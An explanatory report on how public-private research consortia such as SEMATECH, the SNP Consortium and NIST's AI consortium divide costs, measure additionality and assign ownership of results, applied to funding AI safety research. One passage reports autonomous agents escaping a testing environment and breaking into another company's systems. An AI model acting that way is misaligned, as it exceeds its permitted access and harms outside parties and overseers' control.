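# Public-private research consortia and what they teach about funding AI safety work

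## What a public-private research consortium is and why AI safety might need one

A research consortium is a standing arrangement in which several organisations, often rivals, pay for and share research under agreed rules. In a public-private consortium, a government is one of the partners. *Lessons Learned from Public-Private Partnerships* (Peña, Slusarczuk and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US military's research agency DARPA, describes the usual sources of funding. The government puts in cash and expects the other partners to match it in some ratio. Companies and universities pay membership fees. Some partners contribute equipment, materials or expert staff instead of cash.

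The SNP Consortium is a simple case. Ten of the world's largest drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, founded it in 1999 to map the points at which human DNA commonly differs from one person to the next. The project's budget was $45 million over two years, and each drug company reportedly contributed $3 million. All of this money was private, but the consortium worked alongside the publicly funded Human Genome Project and placed its data in a US government database. Contreras and Vertinsky (2016), in *Pre-Competition*, treat it as a leading example of precompetitive research, meaning research that rivals are willing to share because it does not decide which of them wins customers. Any company could use the map to look for medicines, and the members remained free to patent what they found that way.

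The boundary of precompetitive research is partly a matter of choice. Contreras and Vertinsky found no single accepted definition in the drug industry, and one Pfizer executive expected that areas his company then regarded as competitive could later become shareable. Companies may also disagree about the boundary, because toolmakers may compete to sell a technique that drug makers regard as a common tool.

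Free-riding means benefiting from shared research without paying for it. The SNP Consortium published its map without giving members early access, so a drug company that had paid nothing could download the data on the same day as one that had paid $3 million. The members paid anyway because they wanted the map in the public domain before anyone else could patent it.

Additionality is the extent to which a programme causes work that would not otherwise have been done. Suppose a company plans to spend $10 million on testing its AI models, and a government then offers to pay half. If the company accepts and spends the $5 million it saves on something else, total spending on testing stays at $10 million and the public money has led to no additional testing.

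Capture occurs when an organization serves the interests of those it depends on or oversees at the expense of its public purpose. For example, a testing laboratory funded by fees from the companies it tests has been captured if it quietly drops the tests its largest customers keep failing.

### Why companies underfund safety research

AI safety research includes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended, and safety evaluations, which test models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, do both. The economic argument for pooled funding is that these companies do too little safety research on their own.

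*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, makes the usual argument that companies will spend too little on AI safety because it is a public good. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. If a company discovers how to stop models from deceiving their users and publishes the method, its rivals can make their models safer too. The company pays for all of the research but gets only part of the benefit. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others to pay, and when all of them wait, total spending falls below the level that would be best for everyone.

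*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a version of this problem in a supply chain. One developer sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run customer-service chatbots. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each business over the access fee. The businesses then add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Because the bargaining splits the gains after the developer has spent the money, the developer bears the full cost of its safety work but collects only part of the value. In a simplified case, a developer that collects half of the value will turn down any safety measure worth less than twice its cost. Competition, however, generally pushes the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profits, because a business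 with fewer costly accidents takes sales from its rivals.

Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The distinction matters because customers will pay to avoid everyday errors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of frontier AI, finds far less evidence of distorted incentives for frequent, minor accidents than for catastrophic ones. The distortions it lists for catastrophic risk include the high upfront cost of safety research, how easily the results spill over to rivals, a race for market share, and overconfidence in a young industry. The case for pooled funding is therefore strongest for dangers that no customer would pay to remove.

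Safety research also uses computing power, which developers are short of. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer's chips as one stock for which customers, work on stronger models and safety research all compete. Its reference case gives safety 5 percent, which is an assumption rather than a measurement of any company's practice. The competition for chips is real, though. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. A company that moves chips to safety research while its rivals do not will serve fewer customers or improve its models more slowly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that developers do safety research together as one way out of that race.

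A company that pays for a safety evaluation also risks embarrassment, because the results may show the company and others that its product is dangerous. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts reputational damage among the risks a developer runs when it gives outsiders deeper access. How much this fear drives company behaviour is hard to establish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets. But one person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as secret can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. An outsider who sees only the redacted version cannot tell whether the company was protecting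 its trade secrets or its reputation.

In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports that both companies dispute parts of that picture. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, and that it keeps a right to approve reports only with new firms. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but doesn't seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may say so when it has made large cuts.

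More research money would not solve every AI safety problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of expert agreement, observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, the problem was a lack of incentives to use what researchers already knew.

### What outside researchers lack

Universities, non-profits and government institutes could in principle do much of the relevant research, but their researchers lack money, computing power, access to models, and data about incidents.

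Funding is tight across US science. In the 2025 fiscal year, the National Science Foundation, a main public funder of university research, held its total spending steady but made about 20 percent fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent. Allen and Taufer (2026), who report these figures in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, interpret them as a shift towards fewer and larger projects at the institutions best equipped to win them. AI safety researchers at smaller universities compete for the same grants.

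The gap in computing power is wider. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time. About 85 percent of respondents had no budget for renting cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. A US government pilot programme has since given about 900 research teams and educators access to shared resources, which helps with modest experiments but does not give a university as much computing power as a frontier developer has.

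Access to models depends on the developer's consent. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, which lets them send a model questions and read its answers but not examine its internal workings. Evaluators also often get days rather than weeks. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), although in the same week it promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute.

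In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether a researcher with enough money could do without access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how many questions each auditor could ask, how large it was, and how much of the audited model's inner workings it could see. Extra questions and computing power helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate whether a model treats two groups of people differently, but access was decisive for catching a developer that passes off a false answer as the model's real one. Both experiments used small models the researchers had built themselves, so the exact trade-offs will not carry over to frontier systems. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that grants alone can make up for a lack of access to closed models.

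Incident data may be the scarcest of the four. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had seven questions, agreed in advance, that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. California's incident-reporting law did not apply, because it covers only a narrow class of events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. According to The Decoder, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants such investigations to have much more access, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved. Governments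 have little more access than academics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems.

### Six ways to divide payment and control

A consortium could address each of these shortages. Matched funding can raise money, and in-kind contributions can supply chips and model access. A trusted third party, meaning a neutral organisation that holds rivals' confidential data and releases only agreed results, could handle incident data. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of expert views, suggests non-profits as such intermediaries because they could preserve researchers' access to industry resources while shielding research agendas from commercial influence. There is some reason to think rivals would take part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)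 argues that certain safety advances give little competitive edge, and compares them to the aircraft safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

Existing bodies have combined these devices in quite different ways.

| Type of structure | Example | Arrangement in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-led with public matching | SEMATECH (US semiconductors) | Chip makers ran joint research on manufacturing, and the federal government matched their money. |
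| Matched in kind | Innovative Medicines Initiative (European drug research) | Drug companies matched public cash with staff time, data and other resources. |
| Jointly funded but independently run | Health Effects Institute (air pollution) | The US government and vehicle makers share the cost, and an independent body runs the research. |
| Paid for by one liable company | Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (oil pollution) | BP paid for research on the effects of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. |
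| Data pool held by a third party | Aviation safety data | Airlines give confidential flight data to a neutral organisation, which releases only agreed results. |
| Government-led grant fund with company donors | UK Alignment Project (AI) | The AI Security Institute leads a fund for alignment research to which companies also contribute. |

### Research for competitiveness and research for safety

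The main weakness of the comparison with AI is that many consortia served their members' commercial goals. The US chip industry and the Department of Defense organised SEMATECH to make that industry more competitive. According to the Institute of Medicine's *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011), American companies had lost their lead in chip manufacturing, and the department did not want to depend on foreign chips. Government and industry wanted the same result, and the members could use successful research directly in their factories.

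When interests line up like this, it makes sense to let the sponsors choose the projects. Peña and colleagues found that companies value research less when they had no part in selecting it. In safety research, the same right would let a developer decide whether anyone tests its model for dangerous abilities. Researchers may conclude from such a test that the developer should delay a release or pay for safeguards that its rivals do without. The Health Effects Institute and the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative are closer to this situation than SEMATECH is, since both fund research whose results could count against the companies that pay for it.

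Developers do share some interest in hearing bad news. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives every company in it a reason to want such an accident prevented. But the whole industry benefits from prevention, while an adverse finding hurts the one company whose model failed the test.

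Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work also makes models more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. Developers have a business reason to pay for that work, and an equally good reason to keep the results private. They have less commercial reason to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because the best result they can hope for is permission to keep selling the model they already have.

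## How members split the costs and whether total research grew

SEMATECH is the best-documented US test of whether a consortium leads to research that would not have happened otherwise, because economists have compared its members' research budgets with those of chip makers that stayed out.

### Dues, staff and the federal match

Fourteen US chip companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve chip manufacturing in American factories. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that American plants got 80 to 90 percent of their silicon wafers through the production line, while Japanese plants got 98 percent through. He said Japanese plants also produced wafers two to three times as fast with the same equipment.

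SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million a year. Congress allowed the Defense Department to contribute up to $100 million of that in matching funds, and the members paid the rest. Each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996).

| Company's annual chip sales | Dues | Dues as a share of sales |
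|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5% |

The members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, who worked at its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months.

Small companies mostly stayed out. For *Federal Research* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed executives at ten chip makers that had not joined. Most said they were too small to afford the $1 million minimum. Irwin and Klenow report that some companies, such as Cypress Semiconductor, did not want to send their best engineers to Austin for a year or more. A small member might also have had little say over the research.

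The ten outsiders told GAO that they had benefited slightly or not at all from SEMATECH's research, although five thought it was helping the US industry as a whole at least moderately. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would open parts of the programme to smaller firms. It also reported a warning from the president of VLSI Research, which monitored the industry, that SEMATECH would have a free-rider problem if outsiders received benefits comparable to those of members. For its first few years, SEMATECH dealt with this problem by giving members exclusive early access to new equipment.

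### A change of direction and three departures

The founders agreed that American manufacturing was in trouble, but they expected different things from SEMATECH. According to Moore, some expected to receive the next generation of chip technology and others expected joint research on manufacturing. The first plan put more than 80 percent of the budget into work inside SEMATECH, centered on its own factory. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) wrote that the immediate goal was to show that the factory could produce two kinds of memory chip in volume. Moore recalled that SEMATECH spent heavily on production lines early on and made little progress.

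DARPA, which oversaw the federal money, had doubts about this plan from the start. Before releasing funds in May 1988, it got SEMATECH to promise to write a detailed operating plan and spend at least 20 percent of the budget on outside research. In 1989, an internal study found that members intended to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. If those suppliers failed, the members would depend on foreign machines. SEMATECH moved money towards the American suppliers, and by 1991 about 48 percent of its budget went to outside research, mostly through contracts with equipment and materials makers. GAO found that the consortium's own factory was running at about 60 percent of capacity.

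LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later, which cut the membership to 11. All three complained that SEMATECH had given up developing processes for more advanced chips to give money to equipment companies. But research at suppliers was arguably where a consortium was most needed. A better machine is eventually sold to every chip maker, so no single chip maker has much reason to pay for its development.

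### Two reasons to join

Irwin and Klenow distinguish two reasons for companies to pool research, with opposite effects on how much they spend. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, companies had been spending too little on research that would also help their rivals, and membership obliges them all to spend more. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, companies had been running the same experiments separately, and running them together lets each spend less and still learn as much.

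The commitment and sharing hypotheses also have different implications for whether the government should pay. Stiglitz and Wallsten restate the usual case for public support in *Public-Private Technology Partnerships*, which is that knowledge spills over to other firms. A consortium built on commitment would have that problem among its own members, since each would be tempted to leave and let the others pay, so a subsidy helps to hold it together. Sharing saves the members money, so Irwin and Klenow argue that companies should be willing to do it without public help.

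They use a short formula to work out how far a member could cut its own research under the sharing hypothesis:

RE = RI + (1 + λ) × θ × RS

- RE is the company's effective research: everything it learns from its own work and the consortium's, measured in dollars of its own research.
- RI is what the company spends on research independently.
- λ is the subsidy rate, which equals 1 when the government matches members' money dollar for dollar.
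- θ is the usefulness of the consortium's research to this company. At 0.1, a dollar spent by the consortium is worth ten cents of the company's own research.
- RS is the total that all members pay into the consortium.

Suppose 14 members each have chip sales of $1 billion and pay dues of $10 million. The dues total $140 million, and the government's match raises that to $280 million. If θ is 0.1, each member receives the equivalent of $28 million of research, so it can cut its own research by that amount, or 2.8 percent of sales, and learn as much as before. If it does, its total research spending, including dues, falls by $18 million, or 1.8 percent of sales.

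The company cuts its own research spending because it was already funding every project it thought worth the money. It can now get some of that research for less through the consortium, but the next project on its list is no more attractive than before.

In this example, the government's matching subsidy produces no additional research. Without it, each member would still get $14 million of research for $10 million and would still want to join. Adding the government's $140 million leaves each member with the same effective research as before and lets the 14 companies together cut their own spending by a further $196 million.

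Irwin and Klenow point out that θ must have been well below 0.36 in practice. Members had been spending about 10 percent of sales on research before SEMATECH, and at 0.36 they could have stopped their own research entirely. At the other extreme, if commitment were the only effect, total company spending could have risen by no more than the dues, about $100 million a year.

### The estimate of a $300 million cut

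To find out which effect was larger, Irwin and Klenow collected the accounts of 71 US companies whose main business was semiconductors. The data covered 1970 to 1993 and contained 689 firm-years (one company's figures for one year). The sample included only 6 of the 14 founders; IBM and Hewlett-Packard were among those missing.

The two economists tested whether companies spent a smaller share of their sales on research in the years they belonged to SEMATECH. They controlled for each company's research spending in the previous year, its age, lasting differences between companies and changes that affected the whole industry. Membership was associated with a drop in research spending equal to 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales.

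The reduction is relative to what members would have spent without SEMATECH. Their average research share rose from 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards, but the average for non-members rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. The members in the sample spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991. If membership had lowered their research share by 1.4 percentage points, they would have spent about $2.5 billion without SEMATECH, a difference of roughly $300 million a year, which is the study's headline figure.

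Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 current and former members, and five replied. Three said that their total research spending had not changed, which meant that each dollar of dues had come out of the existing research budget. The other two said that SEMATECH had let them spend less. Five replies are few, but they come from the companies that made the decisions and, like the statistics, show no increase.

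Irwin and Klenow conclude that the evidence favours the sharing hypothesis. They regard the lower spending as efficient because members acquired the same knowledge for less money. Members' profits also rose relative to those of other chip makers, as the hypothesis predicts, but the estimates for investment and productivity were too imprecise to support any conclusion.

The method has several weaknesses, some of which Irwin and Klenow acknowledge. It compares members only with non-members, so if SEMATECH pushed outsiders to spend more to keep up, members would appear to have cut back even if they had not. The companies also chose whether to join, and research at those that did may have been going to grow more slowly for other reasons.

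At the National Research Council symposium, Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, raised the further question of how members recorded their dues. If a company stopped counting dues as research, its reported research spending would fall by up to 1 percent of sales even though its actual spending had not changed. That would explain most of a 1.4-point drop.

### What happened when others checked the figures

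In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the headings on their results for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets. One estimate, published as a fall of 1.04 points, was practically zero when recalculated. Another, which gave more weight to larger companies, still showed a fall of about 1.5 points. The sample was also less suitable than it looked, because 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing chips.

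Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and five more years of data. The estimates became less stable, although the extra data should have made them more precise. Estimates of the short-run effect of membership had wide margins of error and ranged from a rise of 1.2 percent of sales to a fall of 6.5 percent, depending on which companies were included and how they were weighted. When Flamm and Wang let the effect vary over time, it differed between periods, which is plausible for a consortium that changed its programme so much.

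They also dispute what a fall in spending would prove. Irwin and Klenow's formula treats SEMATECH's research as a substitute for work that members did themselves, but the two can be complements. Suppose two companies each need $30 million of preliminary research before they can spend $20 million developing a product that will earn $40 million. Alone, each would spend $50 million to earn $40 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million and makes a $5 million profit. Sharing raises total research spending from nothing to $70 million, even though neither company's work leaks to the other.

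Flamm and Wang conclude, with reservations, that SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat. They don't think this shows what kind of research SEMATECH did or whether it deserved a subsidy. The $300 million figure is too uncertain to treat as a measured saving. Still, neither study found a reliable increase, so SEMATECH is not evidence that matching makes companies do more research in total.

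Other studies examined whether members gained. Link, Teece and Finan calculated the rate of return that member companies earned on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, a later review, cites a case-based analysis of members' returns as evidence in SEMATECH's favour. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed that it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. But members can earn a good return even if a consortium adds nothing to total research. Flamm and Wang note that Link and his colleagues did not try to measure the effect on companies' own research or the return to society.

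Flamm and Wang also describe a study by Horrigan of share prices after SEMATECH announced technical results. Prices rose strongly for members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM, but hardly moved for members that mainly made chips. Horrigan found some evidence that non-members gained too. If so, companies that had paid nothing got part of the benefit, and this kind of spillover is the usual argument for a subsidy.

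### Which Japanese consortia worked

Japan's government sponsored many consortia over several decades, so they provide a larger sample. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that participating companies often spent more on research as a result and also got more out of it. The effect on spending is the opposite of the SEMATECH estimate, which suggests that it depends on the consortium and that pooling does not always replace companies' own work.

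In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara then looked at what distinguished the successful consortia. For consortia formed between 1980 and 1992, they counted members' patents in the targeted technologies before, during and after each project, and compared these counts with those of similar companies that had not taken part. In their most demanding comparison, members gained a lasting advantage of about 5 percent. The effect was modest but remained after they allowed for the amount of money spent.

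Consortia did better when their members worked on similar technologies, which Branstetter and Sakakibara measured by how much the companies' existing patents overlapped. Such companies can make more use of one another's results. Consortia also did better when the participating managers described the research as basic rather than applied. In some tests, consortia did worse when members sold competing products, but this result was not statistically significant in the strictest one.

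The size of the budget made surprisingly little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that a consortium's design matters more than its money, but concede that poor data on research budgets could also explain the result. For instance, they usually had to assume that members split a project's costs equally. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because government rules gave many of the patents from joint work to the consortium itself, and members seem to have held some discoveries back until the project officially ended.

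Their interviews also suggest that joint research can complement companies' own research. When Japanese companies thought a consortium's technology had commercial promise, they often started a parallel programme in-house to turn the results into products. In those cases joint research drew in private money, much as in Flamm and Wang's example.

SEMATECH had only some of the features associated with success in Japan. Its members worked on closely related technologies, but many were direct rivals and the research was applied. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80 percent of its research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. Companies are likely to do much of that work on their own.

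### GAO's lessons and the end of federal funding

GAO judged in 1992 that SEMATECH had worked well overall and drew eight lessons for other consortia. The first was that industry should lead and provide at least half the money. Congress had already limited the Defense Department's power to change SEMATECH's research programme, and CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* notes that DARPA's seat on the board carried no vote. GAO favoured industry leadership because the companies knew their own manufacturing weaknesses best and had their own money at stake, reasons that fit research for competitiveness better than research for safety.

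Several other lessons transfer more easily. GAO thought that a consortium should assess the whole industry, including its suppliers, and prepare an operating plan with realistic milestones before it receives public money. If SEMATECH had done this, it might have built a cheaper factory and turned to the equipment makers sooner. GAO also stressed involving senior executives, who had pressed SEMATECH to track late projects. SEMATECH cut its active projects from about 60 to 37 between 1990 and 1992. GAO's remaining advice was to build long-term relationships with suppliers, favour projects that help the whole industry, give smaller companies some access, and not assume that better technology will create jobs at home.

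The eighth lesson was that the government should set criteria for ending its support. Congress had expected to pay for five years, but in 1992 it was considering another $100 million, and nobody had defined when the job would be finished. GAO suggested that the government could stop once American manufacturers had caught up with their Japanese competitors, or once further funding was unlikely to benefit the US economy. It could also reduce its 50 percent share every year. SEMATECH officials proposed that public funding continue until one of the largest members withdrew because it was no longer getting enough out of the consortium, which would have let the companies decide when the funding ended.

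DARPA wanted to phase out the dedicated grant and use the money to fund individual projects from SEMATECH, universities or single companies. SEMATECH objected that this would favour research ten years from use over technology that factories could adopt in two or three. This disagreement is common in consortia that receive public money, because companies value quick results and a government has less reason to pay for them.

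SEMATECH announced in 1994 that it would stop relying on federal money, and the payments ended in 1996 or 1997, depending on the account. By then the government had contributed about $850 million. Moore recalled that the decision surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own." Irwin and Klenow add that, according to reports at the time, SEMATECH and the government had implicitly agreed in 1987 to end funding after ten years if the consortium succeeded.

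After the subsidy ended, the members carried on and contributed more than they had before. Flamm and Wang consider this the only certain evidence that a substantial share of the members found SEMATECH worth paying for. It also suggests that, by the end, the public was paying for something the companies would have bought themselves. The early years may have been different. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the symposium session, thought SEMATECH would probably not have formed without the government, whose involvement made companies feel they couldn't risk being left out. A temporary subsidy can therefore make sense even if a permanent one does not, provided that members come to value the research enough to pay for it themselves. Developers may never value some AI safety research that much, and a fund for it could lose its members as soon as the matching money ended.

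### Testing whether an AI safety fund adds anything

Suppose a frontier developer spends $100 million a year on its own safety research, then joins a pooled fund and pays in $10 million, which a government matches. If the developer still spends $100 million in-house, all $20 million in the fund is additional. If it cuts its in-house spending to $90 million, its dues have replaced research it was already doing, as three SEMATECH members said theirs did, and only the government's $10 million is new. If it cuts to $80 million, total safety spending is unchanged at $100 million, and the government is in effect paying $10 million of what the developer used to spend.

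A cut is harmless if the developer has only stopped duplicating other people's work and spends the savings on different safety research, but it is a loss if the staff and chips move to building stronger models. Duplication is also more valuable in safety testing than in chip manufacturing, because a second team may find a danger the first one missed.

To tell these outcomes apart, a fund would need each developer's safety spending for several years before and after that developer joined. The figures would have to cover staff and computing power as well as cash, because a developer could keep its safety budget steady while moving chips to other work. They would also have to list contributions to the fund separately, to avoid the accounting problem that Flamm raised. The definition of safety research would have to stay the same, or a developer could hide a cut by starting to count work that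 mainly makes its products more useful.

Even with good accounts, statistics alone probably couldn't show whether total research grew. SEMATECH's effect was hard to estimate from six members and dozens of outsiders, and there are too few frontier developers for a better comparison. Records of individual projects would help more. Before a fund announces its priorities, each developer could give it a confidential list of the safety projects it plans for the next year, with budgets. A year later, the fund could check which projects the developer had completed, dropped, or submitted for pooled money.

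Irwin and Klenow's formula also suggests that the better pooled research substitutes for a developer's own, the more of its own work the developer can drop. If such a fund asks developers which projects they want most, it may therefore end up paying for work they were about to do anyway. It is more likely to increase total safety research if it supports work that developers aren't planning, or preliminary work that makes further in-house safety research worth doing.

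## Who owns the results and who may use them

Before a consortium starts work, its members have to agree on who will own the results. Peña and colleagues found four arrangements in the partnerships they studied. Some publish everything, some give every partner a free licence, some share results only among the organisations that did the research, and some let one partner own them outright. They advise settling the question early, because companies, universities and governments start with very different policies.

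### SEMATECH's head start for members

In its early years, SEMATECH licensed its knowledge exclusively to its members for two years. After that, any other US company could use it for a nominal royalty. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help also could not sell it to non-members for one year.

Irwin and Klenow explain the sales ban as a defence against free-riding, but much of the burden fell on equipment makers. In 1990, GAO reported that SEMATECH aimed to pay 30 percent of the cost of developing a new machine. A supplier could pay the other 70 percent and still be barred from selling the machine to non-members for a year. Suppliers needed a new generation of equipment about every three years, so the ban could take up a third of a machine's time on the market. SEMATECH's members had about 80 percent of US chip-making capacity, so few American customers were off limits,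 but the ban also covered Japanese chip makers. Executives at 16 of the 31 suppliers GAO surveyed said they had to sell in Japan to compete internationally.

Of the 13 suppliers in the survey that SEMATECH had funded through contracts, 11 rated the benefits as good or excellent.

Chip makers outside SEMATECH were angrier. In *Semiconductor subsidies tried and failed*, an executive whose company could not afford the dues recalls the company's engineers calling from a trade show to say that a supplier had refused them access to an advanced etching machine because of the ban. The executive thought the rule was aimed at Japan but also hurt American companies. T. J. Rodgers of Cypress Semiconductor testified to Congress against SEMATECH's subsidy and called it "welfare for the rich", according to *T.J. Rodgers Bio*. The outsiders had a fair complaint, since their taxes helped develop machines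 they could not buy.

SEMATECH suspended the ban in late 1991 and also dropped the two-year exclusive licence. Members kept a "right of first acceptance" on equipment that SEMATECH had funded, which let them buy it six to nine months before anyone else.

The change meant that members were paying for machines their rivals could soon buy. This may have strengthened the complaints of LSI Logic and Micron, which announced their departure shortly afterwards. Most members stayed, so they evidently did not need a full year of exclusivity.

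The ban also did not control who owned the suppliers. Semi-Gas Systems, which made gas equipment for chip factories, improved the purity of its systems tenfold in a joint project with SEMATECH. A SEMATECH executive thought this put the company at least two years ahead of any competitor. In April 1990 its parent company announced an agreement to sell it to Nippon Sanso, a Japanese company.

The US government had better terms than outsiders did. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding SEMATECH* (1988) let the department use SEMATECH's intellectual property and technical data as a member could. The department could also pass them to its contractors for defence work, but not to anyone for commercial use. A similar clause in an AI consortium would let a government institute use a developer's testing tools in its own evaluations without handing them to the developer's rivals.

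### How a CRADA divides ownership

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is the contract under which a US federal laboratory works with outside partners. Congress created it in 1986, and Title 15 of the US Code sets its terms.

The laboratory and its partners can all contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property. The partners can also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay them. A frontier developer could lend a government laboratory engineers, chips and access to a model, and pay for extra laboratory staff to do the work. A university that joined would have to find funding elsewhere.

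Ownership of an invention depends on whose employees made it.

| Who made the invention | What happens to ownership | What the government keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The company's employees alone | The company may keep it. | Normally, a free and permanent licence for research and other government purposes |
| Laboratory employees, alone or with the company's | The laboratory may license or assign its rights to the company, and must offer it the option of an exclusive licence in an agreed field. | A free and permanent licence to use the invention, or have contractors use it, anywhere in the world |

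Suppose a laboratory and a developer together invent a way to detect hidden reasoning in a model. If their agreement named chatbots as the field of use, the developer could take an exclusive licence for chatbots, and the laboratory could still license the method to makers of medical software. If several companies had signed the agreement, they could share the rights that a single company would have held.

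An exclusive licence makes sense for a new machine that needs years of costly development before anyone can sell it. It suits a safety method badly, because the holder could stop its rivals from using it to make their models safer. Under the statute, if a laboratory has given a company ownership or an exclusive licence, the government can make the company license the invention to others on reasonable terms when health or safety needs require it and the company is not reasonably meeting them. But the government can do this only in exceptional circumstances, and the company can challenge the decision in court. The power also doesn't cover inventions that the company's employees made alone.

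The statute indefinitely bars the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information that a company gives it. The laboratory may also withhold the results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential business information had they come from the company. Since 2021, an agency has been able to extend the five-year limit to as much as 30 years for technologies that take unusually long to reach the market, such as nuclear technology.

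Five years is far too long to withhold most findings about AI models. Developers replace their leading models within months, so the public would learn about a dangerous model long after people had stopped using it. The laboratory does not have to withhold results, though, and a consortium could set a much shorter period in its contract.

### The terms of the US AI consortium

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses CRADAs for its AI consortium, which it announced in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. More than 280 organisations had taken part by May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and revised the scope of its research. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

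Members contribute expertise, models, data, products or facilities. The stated purpose has shifted somewhat away from safety. In its current invitation, NIST asks for help with measurement techniques that will "promote the development of super intelligence".

NIST gives its contract template to applicants that qualify. The terms it has published cover members' public statements in detail but contain little about inventions. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* (2026) provides a short statement that members may use to describe their involvement, and adds that "Any further public statements should not be made." The statement says that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium. Members must clear drafts of opinion articles about the consortium with NIST before publishing them. The contract must also name every person who works on a project, even temporarily.

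NIST has a good reason to stop companies from advertising their membership as a government endorsement. But as written, the limits would also apply to a university that wanted to say the consortium had suppressed an important finding. A consortium that handles safety findings could ban claims of endorsement and still leave its members free to criticise it.

### How the SNP Consortium kept its map free

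The SNP Consortium's members wanted nobody to own the results. In the late 1990s, several genomics companies were applying for patents on genetic markers. A drug company looking for the causes of a disease may need to test many thousands of markers, and it might have had to negotiate with a different owner for each group.

Publishing the markers would not have been enough to prevent this. US law at the time gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied first. A company could read about a newly published marker, say that its own scientists had found it earlier, and apply for a patent.

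The consortium therefore filed its own patent applications. Once it had found a batch of markers and mapped them in the genome, it filed an application, which gave it an official, dated record of the discovery. It then published the markers and gave up the application before it could become a patent. One way to do this was to convert the application into a statutory invention registration, which could block later claims by others but gave its holder no right to charge for the markers or stop anyone from using them. According to Semiconductor Digest, SEMATECH also used its patents only defensively for at least part of its history, although it filed only about 15 applications a year.

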